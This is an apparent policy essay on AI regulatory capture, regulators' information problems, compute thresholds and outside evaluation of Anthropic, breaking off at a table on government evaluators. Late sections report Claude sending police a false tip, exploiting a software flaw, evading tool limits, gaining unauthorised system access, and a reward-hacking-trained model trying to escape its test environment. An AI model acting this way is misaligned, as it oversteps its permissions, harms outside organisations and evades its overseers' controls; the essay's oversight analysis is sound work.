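The claim about keeping rivals out, here called the moat hypothesis, relies on fixed costs. If every developer had to pay $20m a year for a licence, the fee would equal 0.2% of annual sales for a company that sells $10bn and 40% for one that sells $50m. The larger company might willingly pay the fee to get the smaller one out of the market. The weak-rules hypothesis does not depend on this difference between companies. Removing a safety requirement saves nearly every developer money, so large and small ones can lobby on the same side.

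| | Moat hypothesis | Weak-rules hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers lobby for | Licences and other costly requirements | Exemptions, delay and voluntary standards |
| Their main opponents | Smaller developers and their investors | Safety and consumer groups |
| Who bears compliance costs | All developers, but small ones pay more relative to sales | Few developers pay much |
| Who gains | Leading developers | Developers in general |
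| Who loses | New entrants and customers | People whom the products harm |

Critics of regulation usually worry that it will protect incumbents from competition. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory and casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, who support regulation on moral grounds. The institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the view of its analyst Adam Thierer that AI incumbents often write the rules that bind them. Lawmakers who face public anxiety and lack expertise turn for help to the companies they mean to regulate.

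Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) explains why AI may be especially prone to capture. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which draws on Metcalf's paper, the causes are rapid innovation, the industry's information advantage and the concentration of resources in a few companies. Any of these could lead to rules that shut out competitors or rules that are too weak. For example, a regulator who depends on developers for technical advice might adopt a licence that only those developers can obtain, or a safety test that every model passes.

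Dean Ball, an American policy writer, opposes a central AI regulator but doubts the moat hypothesis. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades, though they have often used existing rules to their advantage. He worries more about groups outside the industry whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies. These groups have the same motive as the butter producers in Stigler's example, who wanted the state to suppress margarine.

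An industry can also warn of regulatory capture to defeat a rule. An entry on the forum LessWrong, *reverse regulatory capture*, uses its title as the name for this lobbying tactic. The tactic works best on people who already distrust large companies.

### What policy experts reported

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed study of AI companies' influence in Washington. In January and February 2024, the researchers held 17 interviews about American rules for general-purpose AI, one of them with a group. The interviewees were policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and foundations, and a few worked in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each of them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered most.

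| Channel | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
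| Media capture | Shaping coverage through sponsorship and contacts | 7 |

People in only four interviews described donations and gifts as important at the time. Agenda-setting is less visible than either. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China, and offered their own voluntary safety policies as a starting point for law. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else involved.

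Wei and colleagues also collected figures on lobbying. The consumer group Public Citizen found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85% of the 2023 group. Industry also accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023. These figures show unequal access but not what the lobbyists asked for.

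Most of the interviewed experts who described an outcome of regulatory capture feared weak regulation or none. They cited attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise the threshold of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. Two of them independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined the French start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from the Act's requirements. Mistral was a challenger, so its wish for lighter rules fits either hypothesis, but the moat hypothesis also requires the leading companies to want stricter rules.

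Only three interviews discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and two of the experts were sceptical. One said that AI companies had no reason yet to protect themselves from competition because their products were not making money. This reason is weaker now that the leading developers sell to very large numbers of customers. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This argument is stronger, but it applies only to companies that train the largest models. A business that adapts somebody else's model for hospitals faces much lower costs, and a licensing requirement could still keep it out of the market.

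The study by Wei and colleagues used a small, non-random sample, and its list of channels may have prompted some of the answers. The counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Interviewees also named 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty, so they would not have agreed on what an uncaptured policy looks like.

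### What news reports can show

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, including lobbying, the revolving door, retaliation against whistleblowers and "ethics washing" (a show of concern for ethics without meaningful action). They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and recorded 249 instances.

The researchers took 25 of the 100 articles at random from a collection they had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. In their public summary, the researchers say all 100 articles came from around those events, but they chose only the Reuters reports on that basis.

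The results varied widely by source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles and 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Researchers who study corporate influence tend to share articles about lobbyists, while a news agency reports lawsuits, summits and official statements. Private meetings with ministers usually produce no articles. The 249 instances therefore cannot show how common each mechanism is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

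The coding also required a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly agreed on 44 and chose entirely different ones for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on.

Some of the mechanisms are not capture under the definition used here. A company that ignores copyright law may be doing harm, but it hasn't influenced a rule. Such evasion of existing law was the largest group in the study after arguments and framing. Taken literally, the figure of "249 cases of capture" therefore overstates how often the companies changed policy.

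News reports are a better record of what companies and politicians argue in public. The most common justification, in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15 articles and appeals to competitiveness in 12. All of these are arguments for fewer rules. A company that wanted rules to protect it from competitors would probably justify them by pointing to danger. The study was less likely to capture this because its list of mechanisms has no entry for lobbying in favour of strict rules. Its evidence therefore fits the weak-rules hypothesis but isn't a fair test of the alternative.

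### What companies submit in writing

American agencies publish proposed rules and requests for information, on which anyone may comment. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will use this procedure to overwhelm officials with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the comments on 40 federal dockets, the public files for such proposals and requests. They removed duplicates, mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, which reduced the 13,698 comments to 2,664, 709 of them from businesses. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

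In comments of equal length, businesses gave fewer citations than every other group except private individuals. Trade associations gave about 1.7 times as many as businesses, government bodies 2.2 times, civil society groups 2.3 times and universities 2.4 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

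About half of the business comments in the study cited the commenter's own organisation's work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced 55% of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

These results weaken the claim that companies win through public comments by supplying more evidence than anybody else. They are less damaging to Wagner's own theory, which concerns volume. Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length, so their main result doesn't show whether businesses write longer ones. They also excluded reports and other documents attached to comments, which might contain large amounts of technical material. And they counted a long engineering argument with no footnotes as a comment with no evidence, although an official would still have to read it.

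Tran and colleagues also could not test whether the comments changed anything, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. The research they review on other subjects is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have more influence on final rules than other commenters do. A study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that agencies did not change the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Officials may cite a well-funded critic mainly to protect the rule in court.

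### Safety research as a reason to wait

A company can also influence regulation through its technical work. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety research can direct attention away from binding law and towards standards that the industry controls. Their main example is testing models for dangerous capabilities. Developers describe their tests as rigorous when they promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but they describe the science of testing as too young for detailed legislation. In its response to SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, Anthropic called the "nascency" of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

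A test may be good enough to guide a company's own decisions and still be too unreliable to decide a court case. Yew and Judge accept that safety techniques may work as intended, and they argue from selected cases without measuring how common such cases are. Their argument would be stronger if a company kept calling the science immature even as it improved, and never said what would make it mature enough for law.

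Another of their examples is the treatment of open models. In 2021 Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final Act exempts it with some exceptions. Many universities and small developers also wanted an exemption, so we can't tell from this whose arguments persuaded the legislators, or whether they would have exempted open-source software anyway.

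### OpenAI's call for licences

The best-known evidence for the moat hypothesis is the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He said that a new federal agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability, and be able to withdraw licences, because powerful models could cause serious harm. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects. Critics pointed out that OpenAI was the market leader and could have obtained a licence more easily than any newcomer.

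OpenAI's other lobbying does not fit that suspicion well. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk under the AI Act, which would have brought heavier duties. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. OpenAI could reply that its positions were consistent, since it wanted licences for highly capable future models and lighter duties for the models it was then selling. But a company trying to keep out competitors would have been unlikely to object to expensive duties on products like its own, since its rivals would also have had to meet them.

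SB 1047 is a more direct test. The bill covered models that cost more than $100m to train, and would have required their developers to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how large parts of the technology industry fought the bill, although it covered only a narrow class of advanced models. OpenAI opposed it and said Congress, not the states, should make such rules. Google and Meta also objected, as did many start-up investors, who feared it would discourage the release of open models on which young companies build. Anthropic first asked for amendments and then told the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

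Most of the leading developers were thus on the same side as the start-up investors, as the weak-rules hypothesis predicts. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind because of the evidence or because of the politics of Washington. But if OpenAI had wanted licensing in order to keep out competitors, licensing should have become more attractive to it as they caught up.

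### Anthropic and its critics

Anthropic is a harder case because it has kept asking for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a wave of state laws that was damaging start-ups.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed to SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic had supported that year. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. He said Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard.

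The exemption considerably weakens the accusation. With the invented $20m cost used above, a start-up below the threshold would pay nothing, a company with revenue just over $500m would pay 4% of its revenue, and one with $10bn would pay 0.2%. Any moat would therefore protect large companies from medium-sized ones. The actual cost of SB 53 is also likely to be modest, since it mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

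A large company can still gain an advantage over other large developers from a rule that exempts start-ups. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that they spend little on compliance while competitors have to catch up. Two years before SB 53 passed, Anthropic had published a safety policy of the kind the law requires. Other interviewees suggested that some companies may sincerely prioritize public safety, and that some may support a rule because a rival's behavior is unpopular. Since any of these motives would lead a company to endorse the rule, its motive can't be inferred from the endorsement alone.

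A year after Sacks's post, Anthropic faced the opposite complaint. On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal safety bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

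The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Independent evaluators would check the developers' models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at the publication *Transformer*, wrote that the draft made models much harder to block and set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft had made him "viscerally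 angry".

Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. Public-interest arguments also support some of the other terms. An official could abuse the power to block a model, and a court hearing protects against that. The high thresholds, which mirror those in California's laws, would keep the government from intervening over minor risks, but they would also prevent it from blocking a model that seemed likely to help criminals steal $800m.

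The draft is hard to reconcile with Sacks's accusation. A company that wanted to keep rivals out would be unlikely to let evaluators certify themselves or make the government prove its case in court. The provisions that drew the most criticism reduce the burden on every frontier developer. Here the company's proposal looks more like an attempt to get weak rules, though whether it counts as weak depends on the alternative. It would add duties that federal law does not now impose, but it is looser than the FRONTIER Act and would replace existing duties in some states.

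In another public appeal, a letter of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five kinds of safety regulation for all frontier developers and drew attention to those that Anthropic had already adopted voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) connects the proposals with one of his reasons for founding Anthropic, which was to reduce the risk from every company's models, not only its own. Externalities give a company another possible reason to want such rules. A developer that pays for safeguards when its competitors do not is at a disadvantage, so it may sincerely want a law that binds everyone. But the same facts are also consistent with the staffer's explanation that a company asks the law to require what it already does.

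Terry writes that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Some critics do want regulation. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but argues against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending shows which policies people in the industry will pay for. Most of the money goes through super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. As Birhane and colleagues mention, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg have spent money to support industry-friendly policies. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman backed the super PAC Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with commitments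 of more than $100m. Meta set up its own super PACs.

Leading the Future argues that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies and help China. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state safety law for large AI developers. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20m to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said it did not want companies opposed to regulation to be the only ones spending. The totals for the whole campaign will be larger than these announced sums.

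If leading developers wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, their executives should be spending against the investors who finance new ones. Brockman instead spent on the same side as Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI start-ups. He used his own money, not OpenAI's, but his wealth depends largely on the company's success. Anthropic's donation better fits a motive of keeping out competitors, though it fits a sincere concern about safety equally well. The early commitments to Leading the Future alone were at least five times as large as Anthropic's donation.

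The donations also show that frontier developers have different interests, so the phrase "the industry" is misleading here. The same rule may cost Meta a great deal and Anthropic very little.

### What would count as proof

A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of capture because companies can support good rules as well as captured ones, as Peltzman's example of drug approval shows. Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires proof that the industry's action moved policy away from the public interest. Anthropic's draft had not become law by early December 2026, so it could be at most an attempt at capture.

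To establish the moat hypothesis, an investigator would look for provisions that burden rivals without making anyone safer. A rule requiring every developer to employ 50 compliance staff, whatever its models could do, would be a good candidate, but a requirement to test the models would be a poor one, even if a large company had proposed it. The investigator could then use earlier drafts, emails and records of meetings to find out who asked for the provision and whether legislators adopted it because of that request. After the law took effect, the investigator could check whether fewer companies entered the market than in places without the rule, and whether this was due to the provision or to the cost of computing power.

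A safeguard that legislators removed or weakened at the industry's request would support the weak-rules hypothesis if, on a reasonable estimate, it would have prevented more harm than it caused. The industry's victory over SB 1047 does not meet that standard by itself. Academics and members of Congress also opposed the bill, and people who care equally about safety still disagree about whether it was a good one.

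A company's behaviour when its interests change is also evidence of its motives. If Anthropic supported a requirement that cost it more than its competitors, a commercial motive would become less plausible. Dropping its support for outside evaluation after a bad result would instead cast doubt on its sincerity.

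## What regulators can and cannot know about AI

Even regulators who haven't been captured by industry can write bad rules because they don't know enough. Some of the knowledge they need is spread among the people who use a technology. Companies have other information that they may prefer to hide, and some facts haven't been discovered yet. These gaps need different remedies, since a subpoena can make a company disclose what it knows, but learning what nobody has measured takes new research.

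### Knowledge scattered among many people

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central planning, that an economy depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half-empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people, changes daily and is lost when it is turned into statistics, so a planning office cannot collect it. Prices let people act on it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

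Much knowledge about AI is of this kind. The same model may draft letters for a school and summarise patients' notes for a clinic. A nurse may notice that it misreads an abbreviation that only her clinic uses, which no official would have thought to test for. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong one against requiring officials to approve each use in advance.

Hayek's argument about local knowledge is weaker against rules that address what a model can do regardless of who uses it. He accepted that well-chosen experts may be the best people to command scientific knowledge, though somebody still has to choose them. Whether a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus is closer to a scientific question than to a question about conditions at one clinic. Prices also carry little information about externalities, such as the losses of people defrauded with a model's help.

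### Knowledge a company keeps to itself

David Baron and Roger Myerson, in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), asked what price a regulator should allow a monopoly to charge when only the monopoly knows its costs. A firm will exaggerate its costs if it expects that reporting higher ones will get it a higher price. The regulator can prevent this by setting a price and a lump-sum payment (or tax) for each cost the firm might report, so that the firm earns the most by reporting truthfully. To keep an efficient firm from posing as a less efficient one, the regulator must still leave it an information rent, as in Laffont and Tirole's model of capture.

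The best price for a firm with cost c per unit is

p = c + (1 − α) × F(c)/f(c)

Here α is the weight the regulator gives to a dollar of profit compared with a dollar of benefit to customers. F(c) is the probability that the firm's cost is c or less, and f(c) is the probability density at c, which measures how likely the cost is to be very close to c.

Suppose the regulator knows only that the cost lies between $10 and $20, with every value equally likely, and gives profit no weight (α = 0). Then F(c) is (c − 10)/10, f(c) is 1/10, and their ratio is c − 10. The rule becomes p = 2c − 10, so a firm with a true cost of $14 may charge $18.

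Even a regulator who cares only about customers would require the extra $4, because it makes lying less attractive to firms with lower costs. A firm that reports $14 and must charge $18 sells fewer units, so a firm with a cost of $11 that also reports $14 profits from its hidden cost advantage on fewer units. The regulator can then leave less profit to every firm with a cost between $10 and $14, but in exchange it accepts lost sales from firms with costs near $14. No firm has a cost below $10 to hide, so the price at a cost of $10 is exactly $10.

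If customers buy 50 − p units at price p, the firm with a cost of $14 per unit sells 32 units at $18 and earns $128 on them. The regulator adds a payment of $28, for a total profit of $156. If the firm instead reported a cost of $15, it would sell 30 units at $20 and earn $180, but after a tax of $25 it would keep $155, a dollar less than if it had reported honestly. A regulator who always set the price equal to the reported cost would have to let this firm make $198 in profit to get an honest report.

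AI regulators don't set prices, so the model applies by analogy. They are more likely to need to know the cost of a safeguard or the result of an internal test. If officials plan stricter duties for developers that can add safeguards cheaply, every developer has a reason to call safeguards expensive. To get a truthful answer, officials must offer something in return, such as confidentiality or a lighter duty, or obtain the evidence themselves. The model also assumes that the regulator knows the range of possible costs and that the firm knows its own cost exactly.

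### Knowledge nobody has yet

Regulators sometimes have to act before anyone knows what compliance will cost. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways of doing so. AI agents, for example, are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. If each hour an agent runs without monitoring creates some risk to outsiders, a regulator could charge developers for each unmonitored hour or set a maximum number of hours. Developers facing a charge would cut back until a further cut would cost them more than the charge, so the regulator can't be certain how many unmonitored hours would remain. A limit would make the number of hours certain but leave the cost of compliance uncertain.

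Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of the charge is

Δ = σ²(k − h) / 2k²

where σ² is the variance of the unexpected part of the cost of cutting back, k is how fast that cost rises with each further hour cut, and h is how fast the harm rises with each further unmonitored hour. The charge is better when Δ is positive, and the limit is better when it is negative.

Suppose that costs are equally likely to be $4 an hour higher or lower than expected, so that σ² is 16, and that k is 2.

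| How fast harm rises (h) | Advantage of the charge (Δ) | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 | Charge |
| 1 | $2 | Charge |
| 2 | $0 | Neither |
| 6 | −$8 | Limit |

In the top row, every unmonitored hour does the same harm. A charge equal to that harm gives the right result whatever monitoring costs, because developers who find it cheap do more of it. In the bottom row, each further hour is much worse than the last. If monitoring costs $4 an hour more than expected, developers who face a charge run two more unmonitored hours than the regulator planned, and those hours do far more harm than the developers save. When harm rises steeply past some threshold, such as the point at which defenders can no longer contain an intrusion, a limit on unmonitored hours set below that threshold prevents the overshoot.

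This argument supports fixed safety limits on AI, but it needs care because the formula treats the cost and harm curves as straight lines near the best outcome, which only roughly describes a cliff. The formula also leaves out uncertainty about the harm when that uncertainty is unrelated to the cost, because neither rule adjusts to it. For AI, the harm may be more uncertain than the cost. A limit of 1,000 hours gives little protection if the danger begins at 300, and a limit on the wrong quantity may give none.

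### Compute thresholds

Legislators who cannot measure danger directly have instead used "compute", the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and an inspector can roughly check it against the number of chips and how long they ran. Nobody can determine a model's abilities in advance this way.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, combined the 10²⁶ figure with the $100m training cost described earlier, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".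 Its provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These thresholds determine which developers have duties, and none forbids training a larger model. The EU also allows a provider to contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold.

Compute can substitute for a measure of danger only as long as the two rise together, and reasoning models weakened that link. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers make them by taking a language model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on problems with checkable answers. Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many compute thresholds written before this method appeared would have missed such models, although the models were plainly at the frontier.

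The Chinese company DeepSeek provides an example. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1, built on V3, the following month. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in use at a time and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For V3 this gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

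That amount of compute is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) observes that R1 showed how much reasoning ability later training could add. A law can count the compute used in that later training, as SB 53 does. It is harder to count the compute used after release, when a customer can get better answers by paying for the same model to work longer on each question.

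More efficient training has a similar effect. Ball put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year, roughly a fivefold gain. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 2 × 10²⁵ in a year and 4 × 10²⁴ in two, which is below the EU's threshold. As companies buy more chips, a fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models, including some from small firms that may struggle to comply. A threshold can thus both miss dangerous models and burden harmless ones. Raising it would help the small firms but miss more dangerous models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

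### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball proposes regulating the company that develops the models. He notes that developers already change their models almost weekly, and that researchers are working on models that would learn continuously, which would make it hard to say when one model ends and the next begins. A rule for developers could cover everything they build, including models they use only internally, as well as their security and research practices. Frontier developers are few and large, so officials can identify them without many more staff.

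A company-based rule still needs a test for which companies it covers. Revenue is easy to check but misses a well-funded laboratory that has not yet sold anything, and research spending misses a small team that gets strong results on a small budget. A small company that builds on a published model might not be covered at all. A large developer's translation tool would face the same rules as its most dangerous system unless officials set different duties for each. Setting different duties would require some of the judgements about models that the company-based rule was meant to avoid.

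SB 53 combines the two approaches, using both its compute threshold and the $500m revenue test. It would therefore not cover a large developer whose models all stayed below 10²⁶ operations.

For internal research, it makes more sense to regulate the company than the model. A developer may use an unreleased model for months to help build its successor. A rule that applies only when a model goes on sale takes effect too late for officials to monitor that work.

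### What outside evaluators saw at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, published an unusually close look at such internal work. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on its training, but it could refuse individual requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

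Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On a composite score of many benchmarks, the rate of improvement was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

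Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and it is not only commercial, because if rapid acceleration is dangerous, publishing information that enables it would be harmful. But a company that wanted to hide embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

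Private access can reveal important uncertainty that public reports omit. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one indicator from the private numbers. The public sentence described the estimate accurately but left out the possibility of a higher figure, which was the uncertainty that mattered most for safety.

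That doubt mattered for one of the company's own safety commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had published a review of the February report, which found that the report's analysis did not adequately support its conclusion. One weakness was a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

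In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but supports a proposal to subpoena the company so that Congress can see the removed evidence. Legislators or officials could read it in confidence, which would address the worry about helping rivals. In Baron and Myerson's terms, the government would not have to offer concessions to get the truth if it could compel disclosure. But compulsion might end the cooperation that gave METR staff time to explain what the numbers meant.

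A subpoena could give regulators the redacted evidence, but METR and Anthropic's researchers were both uncertain how to interpret much of it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls they said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, far above METR's estimate for the company's progress. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found from METR's evaluations of publicly available models that measurement is also becoming harder.

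### When the developer is surprised too

People who use Hayek's argument against regulation usually assume that a company, unlike an official, knows its own business, as a shipper knows which vessels have empty space. AI developers know a great deal that officials do not, but their own models often surprise them.

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to reports cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened, and the tip did not seem to divert police resources. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News'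 *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

Hayek's picture of dispersed knowledge fits this case, but not in a way that favours leaving matters to the company. The police had the tip, Anthropic had the record of how the model wrote it, and apparently neither connected the two until the company went back through its records. No price could have brought the information together, because nobody was buying or selling the tip.

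Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Besides submitting a sensitive form, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders have little evidence to check this against because the company withheld details to protect the organisations involved.

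A more serious set of cases shows how an incident can go unnoticed in a company's records. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a group of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

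The company's knowledge of its own training also had gaps. Developers train models in "environments", which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings from automated monitors.

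These faults matter because models learn from them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's production models did not behave as badly. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws contributed to the real incidents, though it does not claim they were the only cause. Someone had to run an experiment to learn how this training affected the model, so neither officials nor a manager could have found out by asking the right employee.

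All of this weakens the argument that AI companies should regulate themselves because they know more about their systems than regulators do. A promise to disclose problems covers only the problems a company has noticed, and competition cannot reward a developer for fixing faults that neither it nor its customers have seen. However, Anthropic's record should not make it look worse than rivals that report nothing, because a company that looks for problems less will usually have fewer incidents to report.

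A company's ignorance does not mean that officials know more. They would have been even less likely than the company to find one false tip among millions of transcripts, and a detailed rule based on past failures might miss new ones. A duty to report incidents has a related weakness when the time limit runs from discovery, because the deadline never starts for a developer that doesn't look for incidents. SB 53 sets its deadline this way, generally allowing 15 days.

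Rules can instead require companies to keep logs of what their agents do, search them at set intervals and let outsiders examine samples. The January incident supports outside examination in particular, because a request from METR led staff to the missing transcripts. Similarly, a disclosure by OpenAI about its own models prompted the July search. The false tip also supports rules for companies over rules for models, because it involved a model from Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line, which a law aimed at the most capable systems might not cover.

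### What government evaluators can find out

Governments have set up their own bodies to test models, but their resources and powers differ widely.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
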